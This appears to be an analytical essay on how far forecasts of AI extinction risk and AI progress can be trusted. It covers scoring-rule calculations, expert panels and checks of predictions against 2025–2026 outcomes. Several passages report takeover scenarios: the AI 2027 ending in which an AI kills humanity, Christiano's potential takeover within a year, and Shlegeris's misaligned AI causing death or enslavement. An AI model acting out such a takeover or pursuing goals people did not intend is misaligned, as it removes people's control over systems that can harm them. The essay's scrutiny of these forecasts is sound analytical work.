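Deduction means calculating a probability from a reliable model. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Holmes can put his chance of catching a thief at exactly two thirds because he has worked out what the thief is looking for and where it might be. Some researchers have tried to estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were sound, we could not use it to work out whether people would lose control of such an AI.

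That leaves subjective estimates, in which forecasters give a number based on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the tournament participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation. One participant suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Forecasters also have to allow for the chance that their own reasoning is wrong, and no model can supply that probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for flawed risk calculations includes it but gives no way to calculate it.

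Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting skill in one field need not carry over to another, so a good record elsewhere may not be a reason to trust a forecast made without a model. For example, nobody would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

This is Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument, and the tournament supports it, because accuracy on 38 short-run questions was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk. The argument applies equally to low estimates. If 3% has no good justification, neither does 0.38% or the word "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but that does not make the low estimates any better justified.

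### How many forecasts would expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record could not reveal an exaggerated tail risk even if skill did carry over. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.

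F is the better forecaster, but any score depends a good deal on luck. They calculate that F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to outscore G with 95% confidence under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

Those counts assume that F and G answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from which questions each happened to get and how those turned out. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G then give identical forecasts for every event with a true probability of 1% or more, so their scores differ only on the rarer events.

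Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and p for the true probability of an event rarer than that. If the event happens, F's log score differs from G's by ln(p/ε), which is negative, so F loses. If it does not happen, F gains about ε − p. Weighting each result by its probability, and adding over all values of p from 0 to ε, gives F's average gain per question:

∫ [p ln(p/ε) + (ε − p)] dp = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4 = 0.000025

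The average squared difference is found in the same way. Nearly all of it comes from events that happen:

∫ p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4

The standard deviation is the square root of this, ε/2, or 0.005. After N questions, F's expected lead is 0.000025N, while the typical size of the luck is 0.005√N. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 times the luck:

√N = 1.645 × 0.005/0.000025 ≈ 329

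N is therefore about 108,000 questions. Only one in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, so all the evidence on such events comes from about 1,100 questions.

A similar calculation for the Brier score gives F an average gain of ε³/3 with a standard deviation of ε²/√3, so N is about 81,000.

| Forecasts needed for 95% confidence | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
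| F and G answer the same questions | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| Of those, events rarer than 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

(These figures use the normal curve, which is only approximate here. Just five or six of the 1,100 rare events would be likely to happen, so luck is more lopsided than the curve allows. A correction for this raises the log-score figure to about 140,000.)

An organiser who wanted to catch G could leave out the common events and ask about 1,100 rare ones. The 2022 tournament had only a fraction of that number of questions, but a large project could manage it, especially with AI systems as forecasters. A gross overestimate could be detected with fewer questions. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be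 only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

"Undetectable" is therefore too strong a word for a forecaster who never goes below 1%. It is much closer to the truth for smaller floors, because detecting a floor of ε takes about 11/ε rare events, or about 11 million for a floor of one in a million. The superforecasters' probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so no practical test could distinguish it from a probability ten times lower.

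The calculation is also too optimistic about real forecasters, since it assumes that F and G know the true probabilities and make no other mistakes. Someone would also have to find 1,100 rare and reasonably independent events. But the main limit on such a test is the one that Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with the aliens. Even if the test showed that a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rare storms or bank failures, it would remain uncertain whether the same person exaggerates the chance of human extinction from AI.

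Unsure forecasters get the best expected log score by naming the average of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor note this in a footnote, which corrects their claim that the log score encourages such forecasters to name the top of the range. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, for example, gets the best expected score by forecasting 5.05%. That is far above the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the forecaster's actual probability once both possibilities count.

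### Hickman's and Alexander's replies

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later joined the forecasting site Metaculus, defends giving probabilities even to events without a clear reference class. She argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different readers. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would increase existential risk, she asks by how much.

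Hickman uses the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example. In the weeks before it, newspapers published confident articles both predicting and dismissing an invasion. Metaculus's forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a crowd's forecast can be more useful than a collection of conflicting articles. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, accept forecasting for geopolitics, where there have been plenty of earlier wars.

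In her other example, Hickman imagines someone who puts AI risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. The mistake helps her case, since nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" instead of each number.

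Readers may still misunderstand precise numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. The tournament has also given little support so far to Hickman's hope that short-run records will show the public whom to trust.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has defended giving probabilities to one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him, but they object to using these particular numbers in policy. Better evidence could in theory remove that objection.

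Alexander had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, ten times the AI experts' median in the tournament. In a 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he considered the obvious excuses for ignoring the tournament's results and rejected most of them, because the participants were intelligent, they agreed on questions with good data, and the incentives seemed reasonable. But he found that one forecast was already too low. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and according to a leak, GPT-4 had cost $63 million.

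He eventually moved his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He said this was as low as he could get "the mysterious-number-generating lobe of my brain" to go, and joked that he was only copying the participants, who had also refused to budge. He was openly describing a subjective estimate, and so conceded much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about where such estimates come from.

His best argument for disagreeing so much with the experts was that the reasons McCluskey reported hearing, such as the claim that AI could never understand causality, were poor. People who judge forecasts of AI catastrophe can likewise check some of the claims behind a probability, even though they can't check the probability itself. A few of those claims have since proved false.

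### The argument in 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger posted an estimate of over 10% for extinction within a decade, which drew wide attention. The tournament's AI experts had given extinction a 1.1% chance by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than nine times as high, for a deadline about 14 years earlier. He had seen four more years of rapid progress, so the difference doesn't show that either forecast was careless.

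Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign" and listed other well-known people's estimates, which ranged from above zero for Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, through 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, to over 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shendruk is right that nobody measured or calculated the 10%. But she misstates the deadline as 2030, which makes the claim far more extreme than the one Hubinger made. She also says that experts guess no better than anyone else, but the tournament found that they did considerably better than the public on short-run questions.

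In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) was more troubled by the tone. He thought Hubinger had announced possible extinction like a fun fact. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, who in November 2026 saw a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) would disrupt ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war.

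Shlegeris's forecast has the advantage that people can check it by November 2027, unless the damage amounts to extinction. But one uneventful year would prove little. An observer who first thought 20% and 1% equally likely to be the right probability would end the year only about 55% confident in 1%.

Harford cares less about whether the number is right than about what anyone would do with it. He recalls planners at a large mainframe company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped the company. A 10% chance of doom similarly leaves out how the disaster would happen, which a regulator would need to know to prevent it.

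The AI systems in Harford's comparison put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These ceilings are equal to or a little above the tournament AI experts' 2022 estimates for a similar event. The agreement isn't independent support, because AI systems learn from text that includes the tournament's results and the arguments over them. Tetlock is also involved in the project that produced the AI forecasts.

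The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the high estimates altogether. In September, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates reward showmanship, and called most of the doom scenarios preposterous. In November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he noted that Alexander's estimates of between one in five and one in three imply that human extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican presidential nomination.

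That comparison is a weak argument, though it makes the estimate sound absurd. Bettors can judge Rubio's chances from polls and past primaries, and those chances don't limit how dangerous AI can be. Pinker's more substantial objections are that intelligence is a collection of abilities for solving particular problems, and that any system, however clever, can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

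Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied by reviewing Pinker's own record. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger language models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by autumn 2026 Alexander could point to an OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

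This is a serious problem for Pinker's claims about the limits of AI, but less of one for his view that AI will not kill everyone, because how capable AI will become is a separate question from whether it will be hostile or uncontrollable. The tournament's superforecasters were also badly wrong about mathematics, but even assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070, they gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance.

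The mathematician Tim Gowers had also been sceptical, but now says he is too uncertain to argue for any position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues that this uncertainty is a reason for more people to study the subject. He has agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but nobody has better grounds for the 0.1 than for the probabilities of doom themselves. His case for study is stronger without that figure, since research costs little and might reduce the uncertainty.

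Pinker suggested betting on verifiable predictions, which would be a better test than a debate. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the bet has to be about an earlier event on which the two sides' forecasts differ. The Forecasting Research Institute had already looked for such events in a follow-up to the tournament. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and one that put it at 0.12%. It asked them to work together to find the questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds.

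## Forecasts of AI progress checked against 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and for decades the dates they gave tended to be too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though Minsky later said it had misquoted him.

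Forecasters have since erred in the opposite direction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. For 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three, researchers gave later dates in the later surveys than in 2016. But between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models surprised most experts in those two years. Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmark tests.

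### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue it until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each month they answer new questions, most of which have checkable answers, and explain their reasoning. The different kinds of expert hardly differ in their forecasts, and economists, for instance, are no more sceptical of AI progress than people who work in the industry.

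The panel's first report presented a predicted vote share as a probability. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and outcompeting any human software engineer. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 25%. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

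The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a headline date of 2050 for AGI, which is the median only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues complained that the field had too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge anyone's calibration. There are more now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own LEAP forecasts and other people's. A separate survey had asked 421 people to forecast the year 2025. According to Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, it was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025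 AI progress?*

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40% (survey) | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), end of 2025 | 88% (survey) | 81% |
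| Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | 62% (survey) | 82% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey) | $30 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey) | 0.6% |

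(The revenue figures are annualised, which means that they project a company's current rate of sales over a full year.)

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than those of most panellists, so their errors were typically larger than his. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the time horizon by how long a skilled person needs for a software task. An 80% horizon of three hours means that the AI completes three-hour tasks four times out of five. When LEAP asked about the 80% horizon on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd says that most people expected three hours by the end of the year and that AI had reached it by April. This slightly understates the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters, whose medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, but most of the rise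 they predicted had already happened with more than seven months of the year left.

The 421 survey respondents' forecasts for 2025 were close on FrontierMath and on a test of machine-learning research, a little too high on SWE-bench and clearly too low on Cybench, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong a summary of that year's progress. But the respondents were an unusual group. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Even they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many respondents assumed that revenue would at most triple in a year, and Epoch AI estimates that tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

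Todd says that superforecasters underestimated progress most, which matches the results of the 2022 tournament. They may have adjusted their forecasts since then. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did and nine years earlier than the public did.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it has had none. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which could still happen by 2030. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which was too early. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months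 tended to take six to 18 months.

Many of Todd's examples come from a single period of rapid improvement in the same few models, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Forecasters have also been overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. For a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

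### The Riemann hypothesis

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. LEAP's experts later gave AI a 20% chance of doing so by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

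In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In October OpenAI announced a proof of quasi-Riemann, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis by working with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called the quasi-Riemann proof "a result that I thought was complete science fiction".

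The forecasts did not all concern the same event:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Solving such problems becomes "feasible" for AI | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | AI solves one or substantially assists | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 |

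The Riemann proof clearly meets LEAP's condition, which covers a mathematician working with AI. It doesn't yet meet the stricter condition in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), because Alpöge guided the work and journals take months or years to publish. The 17 people who answered the Metaculus question gave a 26.5% chance that its condition would be met before 2030, which is higher than the chance LEAP's experts gave for their easier condition.

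In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes the task as solving long-standing problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem" and gives the forecast as 27 years, or 2050. The date had therefore moved slightly later just before AI began to improve quickly at mathematics. A strict reader might credit the Riemann proof partly to Alpöge, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

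The 2054 date for solving a Millennium problem is less precise than it looks. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. The form of the question also changed the answers substantially. Researchers asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34 years. But even if the wording had doubled the wait for a Millennium problem, the corrected date would be about 2039, still 13 years too late.

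A forecast of a 50% chance by 2054 leaves some chance of an earlier solution, and a single event cannot prove a probability wrong, though it can help us compare forecasters. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, where lower is better, while someone who always says 50% would get 0.25. Todd calls his forecast "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

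### Older trends and logarithmic curves

One of the two main reasons Todd gives for his errors is that, early in 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He therefore often forecast something halfway between that pace and the older, slower trend, but the faster trend continued. His choice was reasonable at the time, since Toffler's *Future Shock* went wrong by assuming that recent rapid growth would last.

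He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the score by the same factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees the first rise as a gain of two points and expects 10% to become 12%.

A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so a better scale for the whole range is the odds, the score divided by what remains (p/(1 − p)). FrontierMath's best score was 2% when the survey opened in late 2024 and about 40% thirteen months later, so the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.67, or about 33 times. At the same pace, the odds would grow by 33^(9/13), or about 11 times, in nine more months, reaching about 7.5, which is a score of 88%. A straight line through the same two scores gives 66%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, somewhat above the odds projection and much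 further above the straight line. It is easy to choose the right curve afterwards, but the 100% limit is a reason to use odds regardless of how well they fit the data.

Neither reason fully explains the Riemann hypothesis. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

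*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known attempt to forecast AI in detail. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In the story, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one ending, the company slows down and keeps control of the AI. In the other, it races China and the AI eventually kills humanity.

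The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 forecasts several times. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. But the best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the forecast of 85%. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with a forecast of three to nine months.

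By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of AI progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. AI revenue had by then exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Other predictions failed. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, leading American companies were not secure against sophisticated criminals, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had hardly moved.

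Both percentages are rough. In February the authors averaged their predictions by category. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75%, or 84% using the median. In August they dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been too optimistic. The rise from 65% to 70–90% is therefore only partly due to faster AI progress.

Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research had been the furthest behind schedule. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so the five-month figure is quite uncertain.

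Newspapers often reported that the authors expected AGI by 2027. That was their most likely single year, or mode, but their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 48% after that or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. This forecast gives a 72% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

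When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to 2035. Several newspapers compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. *AI 2027* was partly responsible for the confusion because it put the mode in the title and the medians in a footnote. After METR's estimate, the authors revised their forecasts again, and all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and are now moving earlier, so any one of them deserves less weight than the headlines gave it.

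The AI 2027 scenario as a whole was always improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its authors chose what they thought most likely on the main points, then filled in details they knew were unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. Readers can fairly grade the main points, but the vivid detail does not make the scenario more probable.

### Are these forecasts only companies' plans?

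Ben Recht, the computer scientist who compared AI doom scenarios with *The Limits to Growth*, argues that *AI 2027* repeats what engineers, executives and investors told its authors, and that AI companies then received trillions of dollars to make it happen. He calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", so in his view readers shouldn't be impressed when parts of them come true.

This is partly right, especially for spending on computers, which companies decide for themselves. But plans can fail, as the Atomic Energy Commission's plan for 1,000 reactors did, and no budget can guarantee a research result such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast that an industry will carry out its plans is therefore worth checking. Coding benchmark scores fell short of the forecast in *AI 2027*, while revenue, which depends on customers, exceeded it.

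Plans can also be good evidence. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Many LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities cited this statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate publicity. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and an AI from OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, apparently solved it about 20 months after his statement.

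Recht's objection is stronger as an argument about policy. If rapid progress depends on companies' decisions, governments can change those decisions, and a forecast should not make the outcome seem inevitable. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this, because it now bases its dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Recht goes too far in claiming that the companies want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets, since the companies need people as customers to meet their revenue targets.

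### From speed to catastrophe

The *AI 2027* predictions checked so far, both right and wrong, all concern events before the scenario splits into two endings. Both endings start from roughly the same premises, so even if every prediction up to that point were correct, this could not show whether the AI would kill everyone or remain under control. The World3 scenarios had the same problem.

Faster AI progress raises the probability of a catastrophe by a given date. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it arrived, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, the risk by 2030 was 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the events of 2026 raise the chance of arrival to 50%, the risk rises to 2.5%. A low estimate that depended on slow progress should therefore go up. But benchmark scores and revenue are not evidence about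 the 5%, which depends on whether people can control such a system and what it would do if they could not.

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of respondents who expected them later. The survey therefore also gives no reason to trust one group's judgment over the other's.

The step from faster AI research to superintelligence remains in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's research has sped up. But many people who expect a long wait think that AI will get stuck for lack of data from fields outside AI research, and METR did not measure that. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants a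 pause until safety work has caught up. If 2027 brings rapid progress but no takeover, that will test only the progress part of his forecast, because a "potential" takeover doesn't have to happen.

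## Forecasts of AI's benefits set beside forecasts of its harms

Faster AI progress would bring both benefits and dangers sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about harms from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and about benefits from 16 June to 7 July. For many questions, the institute asked for two forecasts, one assuming slow progress by 2030 and one assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

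### One panel, two surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers harms of two very different sizes. The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters put the chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 at one in four, which gives the experts an overall chance of about 16% by that date (0.62 × 0.25). They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

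The larger harm is a catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's forecasts of this catastrophe beside forecasts from the benefits survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
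| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

For comparison, the three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and US life expectancy that year was 79.

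The catastrophe forecasts for slow progress are close to the superforecasters' forecasts in the 2022 tournament (0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100), and those for rapid progress are close to the AI experts' (5% and 12%). The two groups disagreed in 2022 about more than speed, because most of the gap remained when the institute asked both to assume that AGI would exist by 2070.

The panel expected the benefits to be uneven. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert forecast growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, more than double their recent pace, and close to 6% in poorer countries, about the same as in the 2000s. Some respondents thought that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty. The panel expected life satisfaction to rise only slightly. The world average was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and most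 median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, regardless of how fast AI advances.

Whether the harm or the benefit in the two surveys is larger depends on which benefit is counted. Rapid progress adds four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. A catastrophe that only just met the threshold would kill about 820 million people, so the expected number of extra deaths is 0.04 × 820 million, or about 33 million. If the gap in deaths from the three diseases widened steadily from 2026, rapid progress would prevent about 14 million deaths by 2050, which is fewer than the expected extra deaths from a catastrophe.

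A comparison based on life expectancy, however, favors rapid progress. Rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the forecast chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Even if that catastrophe killed everyone and cost each person 40 years of life, the expected loss would be 0.08 × 40, or 3.2 years per person, which is less than the forecast ten-year gain in American life expectancy. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could still judge the risk too great.

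Neither sum is good enough to base a policy on. The medians come from separate questions, the average forecast of a small probability is usually well above the median, and few people alive today would get the full ten years. The scenarios also compare fast AI with slow AI rather than regulated AI with unregulated AI. The panel's experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the harms survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

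### A small growth forecast and a large one

Economists' best-known forecasts of AI's benefits differ by a factor of more than 20. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, circulated the low one in 2024. The published paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which an economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each.

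He took the share of tasks that AI could affect, 19.9%, from a study of what language models could help with. A study of computer vision suggested that companies could profitably automate only 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Two experiments with early chatbots found an average saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks concerned. Multiplying the four gives

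0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year of total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

The high forecast came from the bank Goldman Sachs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) used a US government database of more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, up to a moderate level of difficulty. They excluded jobs done mainly outdoors or by hand, and estimated that AI could automate a quarter of all work tasks.

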